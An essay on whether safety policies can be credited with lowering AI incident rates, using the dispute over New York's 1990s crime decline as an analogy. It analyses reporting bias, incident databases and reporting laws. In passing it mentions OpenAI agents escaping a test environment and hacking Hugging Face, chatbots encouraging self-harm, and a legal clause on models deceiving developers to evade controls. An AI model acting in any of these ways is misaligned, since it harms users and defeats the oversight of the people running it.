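# Did safety policy lower the AI incident rate? Lessons from the dispute over New York's crime decline

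## New York's crime decline and who claimed the credit

An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Developers, deployers and governments adopt safety policies, which are deliberate measures to make such events rarer. They retrain models, filter requests, restrict who may use a system, or write rules that require others to do so. If the incident rate, the number of harmful events divided by the amount of use in which one could occur, falls after a policy is adopted, the timing alone does not show that the policy caused the fall. Models, users and reporting habits keep changing, and some of those changes might have lowered the rate without any policy.

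Crime in New York City fell by about 80 percent in the two decades after 1990. The mayor and the police commissioner in office during the steepest part of the fall credited their policies, and scholars have disputed that claim for some thirty years. They still disagree about the causes, even with decades of crime records and many other cities to compare. The question has the same form as the one about AI incidents, but the criminologists did not have AI in mind, so the analogy needs testing at each step.

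### The fall and the new policing

The criminologist Franklin Zimring describes New York's decline in *The City that Became Safe* (2011) as the largest and longest on record for street crime in a big city of the developed world. Between 1990 and 2009, the homicide rate in police figures fell by 82 percent, the robbery rate by 84 percent and the car theft rate by 94 percent. By the end, the homicide rate was below its 1961 level. Crime also fell by close to 40 percent across the United States during roughly the first nine years, but New York's decline was twice as large and lasted twice as long.

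In absolute numbers, the city had 2,262 murders in 1990, fewer than 1,000 in 1996 and 382 in 2024, according to Moskos and Karmen, in *What Actually Brought New York City Back from the Brink?*, a conversation between a former police officer who became a professor and the author of a more skeptical book on the subject. (Other counts for 1990 differ slightly.)

The decline began under David Dinkins, mayor from 1990 to 1993, whose Safe Streets law raised money to hire 7,000 more police officers. Crime was a main issue in the 1993 election, in which Rudolph Giuliani defeated Dinkins. Giuliani chose William Bratton as police commissioner. Bratton had led the Transit Police, then a separate force that patrolled the subway, from 1990 to 1992. He ran the city's police department, the NYPD, from January 1994 to April 1996.

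Much of the theory came from George Kelling, a criminologist who had advised the subway's managers. In 1982 he and James Q. Wilson had published "Broken Windows", an article which argued that a broken window left unrepaired is a sign that nobody cares, and so invites worse damage. In *Declining Crime Rates*, Kelling and Bratton (1998) argue that disorder frightens residents, who withdraw from the streets and from one another, and that predators then act more freely, crime rises, and the neighborhood spirals into decline. Broken windows policing tries to stop this process at the start through intensive enforcement against minor offenses and disorder.

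Bratton's time in the subway suggested another mechanism that does not depend on fear. His officers began arresting people who dodged the fare. In *Cutting Crime and Restoring Order*, a talk at the Heritage Foundation, Bratton (1996) said that one in seven of those arrested had an outstanding warrant and one in 21 carried a weapon. Enforcing a minor rule led the police to people who had committed, or might be about to commit, a serious crime. *Police Strategy No. 5* (1994) made the approach citywide policy, with a plan to reclaim parks, streets and plazas from aggressive panhandling, street prostitution, public drunkenness and graffiti.

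CompStat, which the department introduced in 1994, was a system for managing the police. Until then, Bratton said, the NYPD had compiled its crime statistics twice a year, only to send them to the FBI. Now headquarters received figures every week and plotted them on maps. Once a month, the precinct commanders from each of the city's eight patrol boroughs came in for a three-hour meeting, where they had to explain why crime in their precincts was up or down and what they were doing about it. At one meeting, Bratton's deputy, Jack Maple, asked a commander to map the precinct's drug complaints and then the previous month's drug arrests, which turned out to be on the opposite side of the map. Bratton described the 76 precincts as franchises and crime reduction as the profit he wanted from them. Within two years every precinct commander had been replaced, many because they had earned promotions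 and many others because they had not coped.

Policing changed in several other ways in the same years. The city added some 9,000 officers after 1990, by Zimring's count. The police concentrated on "hot spots", the small areas with the most crime, broke up open-air drug markets, and ran programs against illegal guns. They also increasingly used stop-and-frisk, which meant stopping, questioning and sometimes searching pedestrians. By 2009 they were making more than half a million stops a year.

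### The claims of credit

"We saved over 2,500 lives", Bratton said in the Heritage lecture, within months of leaving office. He said the main reason for the decline was the political will to use the police in different ways. In the chapter *Crime Is Down in New York City: Blame the Police*, Bratton (2005) credits changes in the department's organization and practices.

Kelling and Bratton together made a more careful case. They claimed an "important, even central" role for the police, but admitted that they had a stake in the answer and that nobody would ever know it with scientific certainty. They argued partly by elimination. Unemployment had fallen only from 10 percent when Bratton took over to 8.7 percent when he resigned, and they saw no evidence that drug use or the age of the population had changed enough to explain so steep a drop in crime. They also stressed that they had a theory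 in advance and had predicted that restoring order in the subway would reduce crime there. Subway crime then fell steeply. They considered the subway close to a controlled test because the usual rival explanations (fewer young people, a better economy, a shrinking drug trade) did not apply underground.

The subway experiment was less controlled than they suggest. By their own account, the transit authority had also removed the graffiti, upgraded trains and tracks, fortified the tollbooths, closed off some areas, expanded services for homeless people and begun putting managers in charge of stations. They acknowledge that these changes played some part but maintain that police action was decisive. That may be right, but correctly predicting that crime will fall cannot show which of several simultaneous changes reduced it.

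Kelling went further in a study with William Sousa that used precinct-level data on violent crime, misdemeanors, drug use, school enrollment and unemployment. In their City Journal summary, they credited broken windows policing with preventing at least 60,000 violent crimes between 1989 and 1998. They had no data to prove that CompStat had helped, but everything they saw in six precincts suggested to them that it had.

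Giuliani credited his own policies without such reserve. In his farewell address of December 2001, he named CompStat and the broken windows theory as the "two major pillars" of the city's approach (CNN, *Giuliani Farewell Speech*, 2001). He answered the objection that crime was falling all over the country by comparing New York with other cities. He cited the latest FBI figures, in which murder had risen by 67 percent in Boston, a city that many police chiefs admired as a model, and fallen by 12 percent in New York. This was at least the right kind of evidence, because it compared New York with places that had different policies. He had not hand-picked the cities either, since they came from a New York Times article of March 2000 that held up Boston and San Diego as national models. But he used the figures to show how those cities had done since the article appeared, which does little to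 explain why crime had fallen in New York during the 1990s. By 2007 he was comparing only the start and end of his time in office. In a television interview that PolitiFact examined, he said that he had begun with "the crime capital of America" and left "the safest large city", and that nobody did that without aggressive enforcement.

The people claiming credit also competed with one another. Karmen recalls reports that Giuliani forced out Commissioner Bratton because Bratton was getting the credit, and Moskos points out that some of what Giuliani took credit for had started earlier. Under Dinkins, the police had already acted against the "squeegee men" who washed windshields uninvited and demanded money, and Dinkins's law paid for many of the new officers.

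### Was the fall real?

All these claims rest on figures collected by the police, who had good reason to want them low. Recorded crime is the number of actual crimes multiplied by the reporting probability, the share of crimes that are recorded. If that share stays constant, even at a low level, recorded crime changes by the same percentage as actual crime. To produce an 80 percent fall in recorded crime while actual crime stayed the same, the NYPD would have had to cut the share to a fifth of its earlier level.

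Zimring tested for this with county health departments' records of every death, which the police did not control. Over the 19 years of the decline, the departments' annual homicide figures correlated with the police figures at .999, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. A correlation cannot detect a constant proportional gap, so this tests the trend rather than the level, but the dispute was about the trend.

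For car theft, Zimring compared the police data with insurance industry records. The industry's most complete records for the city show a decline of just over 90 percent, against 94 percent in the police data. Both declines are very large, but the insurers' count leaves almost 10 percent of the 1990 level, about one and a half times the 6 percent left by the police count.

Robbery has to be checked less directly, by comparing ordinary robberies with killings committed during robberies. Individual precincts report the ordinary robberies, while a citywide police office reports the killings, which are harder to conceal, as Zimring explains in Scientific American's *How New York City Beat Crime*. If precincts had been hiding robberies, ordinary robberies should have fallen faster than the killings. Instead, the killings fell by more than the 84 percent recorded for other robberies. This is the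 weakest of the checks because it assumes that a robbery in 2009 was about as likely to end in death as one in 1990, and better emergency medicine would undermine that assumption. Victim surveys also confirmed the drop in robbery and burglary.

The Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* quotes a similar argument from Bratton. Victims need an accurate police report to claim insurance for a stolen car, and recorded car theft had fallen by 90 percent since 1993. Grand larceny, the easiest crime to downgrade because an officer can simply record a lower value for the stolen goods, had fallen by only about 55 percent. If manipulation had driven the decline, one would expect grand larceny to have fallen more than car theft.

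Manipulation did happen, though. Eterno and Silverman (2010), in *NYPD's Compstat*, examined whether police managers felt pressure from CompStat to lower their crime figures, and whether that pressure made the figures less accurate. Press coverage of their survey, quoted by The Society Pages, described commanders or their aides going to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing a complaint or into changing their story. A larger survey in 2012 went to 4,069 retired NYPD officers. Almost half replied, and Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014) analyzed 1,770 responses in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*. Among officers who retired before CompStat, between 1981 and 1993, 30.3 percent personally knew of at least one case in which someone had altered a crime report to make the numbers look better. The share was 34.5 percent for those who retired under Giuliani and 55.5 percent for those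 who retired between 2002 and 2012. Respondents described burglaries recorded as trespass, larcenies recorded as lost property, and a robbery that an officer split into two misdemeanors, a larceny and an assault. About 58 percent of all respondents doubted that major crime had fallen by 80 percent.

These numbers count officers who knew of a case, and they cannot tell us how many crimes went missing. An officer who knew of one altered report in a twenty-year career counts as a yes. The timing also fits badly with the idea that CompStat invented the decline. Officers who left under Giuliani reported hardly more manipulation than their predecessors, and it was in the 1990s that murder fell by 70 percent. (The timing is blurred, admittedly, since the survey told anyone who retired in 1994 or later to draw on everything they had seen from 1994 on.)

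Eterno and his colleagues found more direct evidence in hospital records. Emergency room visits for assault rose 90 percent, from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline in assaults. Visits for assaults with firearms rose from 224 to 514. The firearm count must be incomplete, since Bratton had put the number of shooting victims at about 3,000 in 1996, and better recording may explain part of both increases. Still, the hospital figures are a good reason to distrust the police figures for assault, an offense that none of Zimring's independent records covers.

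An official review gives a rough measure of how much downgrading distorted the crime figures. Police Commissioner Ray Kelly ordered it in early 2011, after research by Eterno and Silverman and news coverage of secret recordings by Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer who suffered retribution for exposing the downgrading of crimes (Morganteen, 2013). The former federal prosecutors who conducted the review estimated that the police should have recorded 619 more felony assaults in 2009, on top of more than 16,000, and 782 more in 2010, according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). The prosecutors also recalculated the year-to-year change in each type of crime.

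| Offense | Reported change, 2009 to 2010 | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

Every correction makes the police look worse, but none reaches a full percentage point. If the largest error, the one for assault, had recurred every year for 19 years, it would have compounded to about 18 percent, and a recorded fall of 80 percent would have been a true fall of about 76 percent. The review may well have missed some of the problem. Eterno and colleagues object that it examined the department's auditing system and not the written complaints. If an officer talked a victim out of complaining, there would also be no record to audit.

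So the manipulation undermines any claim that depends on a few percentage points, such as a commander's boast about last year, and it leaves the trend in assault and larceny uncertain. It does not cast doubt on the fall in homicide or car theft, and it could hardly account for the fall in robbery. The social psychologist Donald Campbell warned in 1976 that the more a statistic is used to make decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it. An AI developer whose reputation depends on its own count of incidents faces much the same temptation as a precinct commander before a CompStat meeting.

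### What a claim of credit has to show

Bratton's figure of 2,500 saved lives is the difference between the number of people who died and the number who would have died under some other kind of policing. Nobody could observe the second number, because it is a counterfactual, which describes what would have happened without the policy. Every claim of credit depends on a counterfactual, but Bratton did not state his.

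Suppose a developer adds a safety filter to its chatbot on the day it releases a new model, and harmful answers drop from 100 to 60 per million conversations. If the new model would have given 70 harmful answers per million without the filter, then the counterfactual is 70, and the filter accounts for only 10 of the drop of 40. The new model is a confounder, a factor other than the policy that is linked to the policy's adoption and also changes the outcome. In New York, possible confounders included the fading of the crack epidemic, which was under way when the new policing began.

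The claimants also tended to conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether crime fell, whether policing contributed, and whether this particular kind of policing contributed. In his 2007 remark, Giuliani went straight from saying that crime fell to saying that this kind of policing contributed.

One can accept the first two and still doubt the last, as Zimring more or less does. He has no doubt that the police made a major contribution, because crime fell much further in New York than in other large cities, but he gives the famous tactics much less credit. He rates the focus on hot spots and the closing of public drug markets as effective, and CompStat, the additional officers and the gun programs as probably effective. He considers the value of aggressive stops and misdemeanor arrests unknown. He thinks New York never carried out broken windows policing. As first designed,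 it would have steered police away from the areas with the most crime, where the NYPD concentrated its efforts. The city also never increased arrests for prostitution, a standard example of the disorder the theory targeted.

Kelling, who helped to invent broken windows policing, was sure that he had watched New York practice it. He and Zimring disagree partly about crime and partly about what the term covers. New York did practice broken windows policing if that means any serious effort against minor offenses. But Zimring's objection has some merit if the term means the 1982 program, which paid attention to neighborhoods that were only beginning to deteriorate. Nobody can credit a policy before establishing what it consisted of in practice, and the name officials gave it is not a reliable description.

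AI safety policies raise the same difficulty because they also tend to come in bundles. A developer may announce a single "safety update" that contains a retrained model, a filter, an age check and a new team to review suspicious accounts. Records that the developer does not control could establish that harm became rarer. To show that the update contributed, one would need to compare the results with those of similar systems that went without it over the same months. Crediting the age check would require a case in which only the age check changed.

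## What AI incident counts measure, and where a rate has fallen

Published counts of AI incidents are rising. The AI Incident Database (AIID), an open archive launched in 2020, has 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field. The annual number stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a much larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

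The counts have continued to rise. Two editions of Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) list 108 entries added to the AIID between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 between May and July 2026. Since the editors number entries consecutively, they must have added 109 from February to April. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,530 incidents and hazards in the OECD monitor earlier in the year, and by mid-September the monitor held about 17,048.

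The New York dispute was about why crime fell, but the number of recorded AI incidents has not fallen, so a safety policy cannot have lowered it. Anyone who thinks AI is becoming safer must mean that incidents are growing more slowly than use, which depends heavily on how one counts both.

### What the two databases record

The AIID includes harms and near harms, even if they are only alleged. Members of the public submit material, mostly news articles, and the editors decide whether it describes a distinct incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Human review improves the records but is slow, and the collection leans toward English-language media and conspicuous events.

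The OECD's automated monitor uses Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, in which harm has occurred, hazards, in which it plausibly could, and everything else. The OECD acknowledges that this measures news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks which of 14 themes are gaining or losing media coverage relative to the others, which doesn't show whether the harms are becoming more or less common.

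An entry in either database is therefore roughly a news event, and the harm behind it varies enormously. On September 2, 2026, OECD's *AIM* (2025) listed a romance scam in Taiwan in which a gang used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Thirteen days later it listed, also as one entry, a bank executive's warning that AI could lead to job losses. The warning is classed as a hazard, which users can filter out, but the total of 17,048 includes hazards. Another entry combines the escape of OpenAI's agents from a security test with an unrelated copyright lawsuit, and two entries on consecutive days appear to describe the same Anthropic report on misuse. Police forces also have problems with definitions, but they count each robbery separately. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) consider it unresolved whether an AI failure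 that recurs, or that harms many people through many deployments of one model, should count as one incident or many.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Some of the duplication comes from the monitor's four-day processing window, because an article that appears a week after the first reports can start a new entry, and a lawsuit that stays in the news for months can start several.

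### Exposure, harm and reporting

Three quantities determine how many incidents end up in a database:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability

Zimring's checks on New York's crime figures dealt with the last of these. He could largely ignore exposure because a city's population changes slowly, but AI use can multiply within a year. The comparison with New York is therefore weakest here, and a raw count is nearly useless as a measure of safety. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name the same three factors and warn that an uncorrected count cannot separate them.

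Dividing the incident count by exposure gives an apparent rate, which is harm per unit of exposure multiplied by the probability that harm is reported. A fall in the apparent rate could therefore come from less harm per unit of exposure or from less reporting. The invented figures below show how misleading this can be.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000 million | 3,000 million |
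| Harmful events per million uses | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful events | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 1.5% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 90 |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The count falls by 10 percent and the apparent rate by 70 percent, even though each use is as dangerous as before and harmful events have tripled.

A modest loss of interest at every stage of reporting can produce a drop from 5 to 1.5 percent. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that an AI system was at fault, record it, and get that record to a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. If 60 percent of cases pass each filter, 4.7 percent (0.6 to the sixth power) pass all six. Lowering the pass rate at each filter to 50 percent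 leaves 1.6 percent, which cuts the count by about two thirds.

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where a news-based count can be checked against a better one. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total miles driven each year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025 with the AIID's entries on self-driving cars. The AIID never had more than four entries in a month, while the state received as many as 22 reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late reporting, raised the correlation to 0.199 at most.

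For New York's homicides, the equivalent check gave a correlation of .999. The contrast is a little unfair because Zimring compared yearly totals of hundreds or thousands of deaths, while a series that moves between zero and four has so much chance variation that it could hardly correlate strongly with anything. Even so, nobody could tell from the AIID whether collisions rose or fell in the months after a new rule for self-driving cars.

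Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of AIID entries by the miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the count stayed roughly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They take this as a sign that the incidents are explained by more driving rather than more danger per mile. That is plausible, but the decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 27 percent of the time if the rate were constant). The incident count also still comes from the news, and reporters may have lost interest in minor robotaxi mishaps.

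### How recording practices move the counts

The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute this to a limitation in data collection rather than a true decline in incidents. Intake then jumped in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. A developer that introduced a safety policy at the start of 2022 could have cited that year's fall in reports as evidence that the policy worked, even though the fall was due to limited data collection.

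Counts can also rise because an editor searches for more cases of one kind. In 2026 Atherton saw reports of AI-generated videos about an election in Kosovo, and worked backward through the local press to find earlier cases that the international media had missed. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo. Without those 15, the increase over the previous three months would have been 24 instead of 39. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of frequency, since they "partly reflect what was researched and processed".

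The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failed earthquake alert from 2023. Stanford HAI notes that the totals for past years keep changing because editors keep adding old events. The latest year's total will tend to look low until the editors catch up. For self-driving cars, events were reported an average of 170 days after they happened, so a policy adopted in the summer could seem to have worked by Christmas only because recent events had not yet been reported.

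Decisions by AI companies can have much larger effects. Mengesha and colleagues found two AIID entries for 2024 that matched their question about self-harm, and 12 for 2025. They also estimated how many harmful conversations each entry represented, and that total rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two of the 2025 entries account for nearly all of the increase, and one of them is based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Without that statement, the same conversations would have taken place, but the database would not have had the entry.

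Some moderation measures have nothing to do with harm. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature that let users make shared conversations discoverable, and removed the existing links in bulk. These removals made up more than 80 percent of the moderation measures that OpenAI took on its own initiative that year and reported under the EU's Digital Services Act, so one product decision raised the count at least fivefold.

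Voluntary disclosure matters most for incidents that happen inside a company. In September 2026 the OECD monitor listed the incident in which OpenAI agents got out of a test environment, hacked Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and misused a public wiki. According to the entry, OpenAI confirmed the behavior and was late in disclosing it. Outsiders will often learn about such incidents only if the developer tells them, so a company that begins to publish its agents' failures will appear to be getting worse and will compare badly with a competitor that keeps quiet. Similarly, a New York precinct that stopped downgrading its felonies would have looked worse at the next CompStat meeting.

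### An 80 percent fall in incidents relative to use

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that incidents involving frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, fell by just over 80 percent relative to use between 2023 and 2025. This is the largest decline in the 2026 literature. They wanted a rate like road deaths per mile driven, but no public data gave one directly, so they built one index of incidents and one of use, and compared how fast the two had grown.

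The incident index averages four series, each expressed as a multiple of its value in 2023 where there was one:

- AIID entries that involve generative or frontier AI;
- OpenAI's disclosures, which combine notices it received under the Digital Services Act, moderation measures it took on its own initiative, and its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organization;
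- Anthropic's disclosures, which combine the accounts it banned and its reports to the same center;
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, of which a George Washington University database had 173 for the three years.

The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens (fragments of text) that models processed, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice to balance the consumer measures.

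By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 times its 2023 level, and the usage index 19.26 times. The ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell to 19.6 percent of its 2023 level, a drop of 80.4 percent.

Trout and colleagues then tested whether the result depended on any one source. They removed each of the nine series in turn, and the final ratio ranged from 11.2 percent, without the ChatGPT users, to 30.9 percent, without the AIID entries. They also removed every possible pair, and the ratio still fell clearly in 35 of the 36 versions. They conclude that no single source or pair of sources accounts for the finding.

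The one exception weakens that conclusion more than they allow. When they remove both the AIID entries and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own disclosures, the incident index rises to 145.8 times its starting level. They rightly dismiss this figure as largely an artifact, because the companies published little or nothing for 2023. But data that thin can't confirm the two-year decline, which therefore rests on the AIID and the lawsuits. Both of those sources depend on an outsider noticing a harm and taking the trouble to report it or sue, and removing one source at a time cannot reveal a bias that they share.

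The incident index also combines measures that should move in opposite directions. When Anthropic bans more accounts, it may be preventing harm, yet the index goes up. This is like averaging robberies, arrests and civil lawsuits to find out whether New York was getting safer. Trout and colleagues acknowledge the mixture and argue that it makes their estimate cautious, because prevented harms raise the index and make the decline look smaller. That argument is fair, but it applies only to the company disclosures.

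A comparison within one company avoids some of these problems. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's combined disclosures grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so disclosures per message fell by only 12.5 percent, whereas a steady decline of 80 percent over two years would be about 56 percent a year. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI got better at finding violations, which would hide a larger improvement. This may well be true, but it would also mean that the reporting probability changed substantially within a year, in the data series where one might have hoped it was most stable. The comparison is also imperfect because several of the disclosures cover only the EU or go to a US organization, while the messages come from all over the world.

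If harm per use stayed the same, the reporting probability would have to fall to 19.6 percent of its 2023 level to account for the full 80 percent fall. That is a fivefold drop, for instance from 5 percent to 1 percent. It would happen if the share of cases passing each of the six filters described above went from 60 to about 46 percent. If the reporting probability only halved, that would explain part of the fall, and the true rate would still have fallen by 61 percent. If it rose by half, the true rate would have fallen by 87 percent.

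For the AIID, a fivefold drop is quite believable. If harm per use had stayed constant while use grew 19-fold, the editors would have needed 19 times as many relevant entries in 2025 as in 2023 to keep pace. Those entries only about doubled, but a small group of contributors and editors probably could not have expanded their work 19-fold in two years, regardless of how much harm occurred. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of growing media attention.

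The lawsuits are harder to judge. They roughly tripled, but people harmed in 2025 may sue in 2026 or later. The database is also far from complete. Elsewhere, Trout and colleagues cite a count of about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140 percent from the year before. The two counts probably cover different kinds of cases, but the gap is wide enough to make one wary of the smaller number.

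The denominator is also flawed, because the number of tokens has grown faster than the number of occasions on which something could go wrong. Newer "reasoning" models use many more tokens for each answer, and Google runs AI on every search query. If the usage index overstates the growth in exposure by a factor of two, reporting would only have to fall by a factor of about 2.5 to explain the whole decline in the incident rate.

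Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say that three annual data points cannot establish a statistical trend, that nobody knows how often AI fails inside businesses, which have reason not to disclose failures, and that the ratio doesn't measure how severe incidents are. They call their conclusion directional, not definitive. They also suggest that part of any real decline came from users learning where AI works reliably, which would be an alternative explanation to safety policy.

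Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did the analysis, and many of the coauthors work for insurers and brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon. Others work for OpenAI and Anthropic. Only Trout is responsible for every claim in the report. The report argues that insurers should offer cover for AI agents, and a falling incident rate supports that argument. But it immediately follows the finding with evidence that the worst losses are growing, which an incident rate doesn't show because it counts a bad refund and a death as one incident each. The examples run from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to the wrongful death suits of 2025.

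I think use has grown much faster than recorded incidents. Some of the difference is probably due to safer systems, but we can't tell from the data how much.

### Chatbot responses about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid the reporting problem by estimating harm without using reported incidents. They estimate that US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million of those conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful responses increased by about two thirds, but their share of the relevant conversations fell from 60 to 33 percent.

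To reach these figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many Americans use any chatbot each week, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI platforms and the proportion of its users who live in the US. Their estimate rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and they applied this percentage to users of all chatbots. They took the share of harmful responses from OpenAI's grades for its own models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By their reading, 60 percent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8 percent from October, after an update.

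The fall in the rate comes entirely from those grades. The number of users and the 0.15 percent are used to calculate both harmful responses and total conversations, so they cancel out in the rate and affect only how much weight each month gets. The 2.4 million for 2024 is 60 percent of 4 million. If OpenAI's grades are wrong, or do not apply to ordinary conversations, the decline is wrong too.

OpenAI's grades probably apply imperfectly to the estimate by Mengesha and colleagues. OpenAI graded its models on conversations it described as challenging, and a model that fails 60 percent of hard cases may fail far fewer typical ones. It published some results only as graphs or relative changes, so Mengesha and colleagues had to make assumptions to convert them to percentages. The estimate applies the 60 percent from January, although there were no grades for models before GPT-4o, which came out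 in May 2024. Models also tend to get worse over long conversations, and many of the suicides in the news followed thousands of messages.

The estimate also assumes that every other chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT did. Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026, and companion apps such as Character.AI are designed to agree with their users. If a third of the conversations in 2025 took place on other systems, and those systems had not improved at all, the share of harmful responses would have fallen to 42 percent instead of 33 percent, and their number would have been about 5 million instead of 4 million. The rate would still have fallen, but by 30 percent instead of 44 percent.

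Still, the grades are better evidence about the models than any incident count, because comparing several models on the same kind of conversation does not depend on how many people use them or on whether a journalist notices a tragedy. The grades are good evidence that OpenAI's newer models do better by OpenAI's own standard. The main objection is that OpenAI graded its own models on a subject over which it faced lawsuits. New York showed what can happen when the people responsible for a number also produce it, so an independent test would be worth having even if nobody at OpenAI cheated.

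Mengesha and colleagues classify this result as "Mitigating", their term for a harm whose rate is falling while exposure grows. They say such a result suggests "existing safeguards are working". But the classification is based only on those two trends, not on what safeguards existed, when they began or whom they covered. It would have been the same if the rate had fallen because chatbots attracted new users whose conversations were easier to handle.

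The inference is more reasonable here than in general, because the improvement appears at two model changes and OpenAI published the grades as part of an account of its work on preventing suicide and self-harm. If the share of harmful responses had stayed at 60 percent, 12 million conversations would have produced 7.2 million of them, which implies that 3.2 million were avoided. Unlike Bratton's 2,500 lives, this number has an explicit counterfactual, in which the older model stayed in use and behaved as before. It still does not isolate the effect of the safeguards, because GPT-5 differed from its predecessor in many ways and some of the improvement may have come from greater general capability.

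Mengesha and colleagues are not very confident in the classification either. They allowed for each harm estimate being too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, though these margins were rough guesses. A simulation using them gave a weight of 58.6 percent to "Mitigating", 31.6 percent to "Unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent to "Escalating", in which the rate rises and exposure does not fall. Mengesha and colleagues add that it would be hard to match such estimates to the period when a particular policy applied, given the data now available.

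Their figures also give a reason to doubt that underreporting always grows. Matching entries in the AIID rose sixfold, from two to 12, while the estimated number of harmful responses grew by a factor of 1.7. If both figures are roughly right, a harmful response was about 3.6 times as likely to lead to an entry in 2025 as in 2024. The entry counts are tiny, and some entries describe safety tests rather than individual users. But the figures suggest that the probability of reporting can rise steeply for a subject in the headlines in the same year that it may be falling for others, so an analyst cannot correct for these changes with one general adjustment.

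Surveys are another way to measure incidents without relying on news reports. The AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders in many countries (though not China) whether their organizations had experienced AI incidents. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 percent said yes, according to Stanford HAI. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent, and the share with only one or two fell from 42 to 29 percent. The survey resembles the victim surveys that helped confirm New York's fall in robbery. Its results, too, are compatible with a falling rate, since businesses were using AI far more. However, a company can report only the incidents it has recognized.

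The OECD reports a more questionable decline, writing on its monitor's website that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". That share can fall without any change in harm, because the denominator grows with every story about AI product launches, stock prices or company profits.

### What reporting laws will make public

Mandatory reporting could in principle keep the probability that an incident is reported steady. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report incidents. In a May 2026 review, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that requires reports of AI incidents specifically.

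The EU's AI Act covers the widest range of harms. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" AI systems and requires reports of serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. Article 55 places a separate reporting duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Near misses do not count as serious incidents. The reports go to different national authorities and to the EU's AI Office, and nobody is required to combine or publish them.

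California's law, SB 53, covers only developers of frontier models and a short list of "critical safety incidents". A developer must report within 15 days if, for example, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk leads to harm. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also covers one kind of event in which nobody has been hurt yet, where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk.

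New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version tied reporting to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, so an event could be reportable under one version but not the other. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither state's law requires public disclosure of the incidents.

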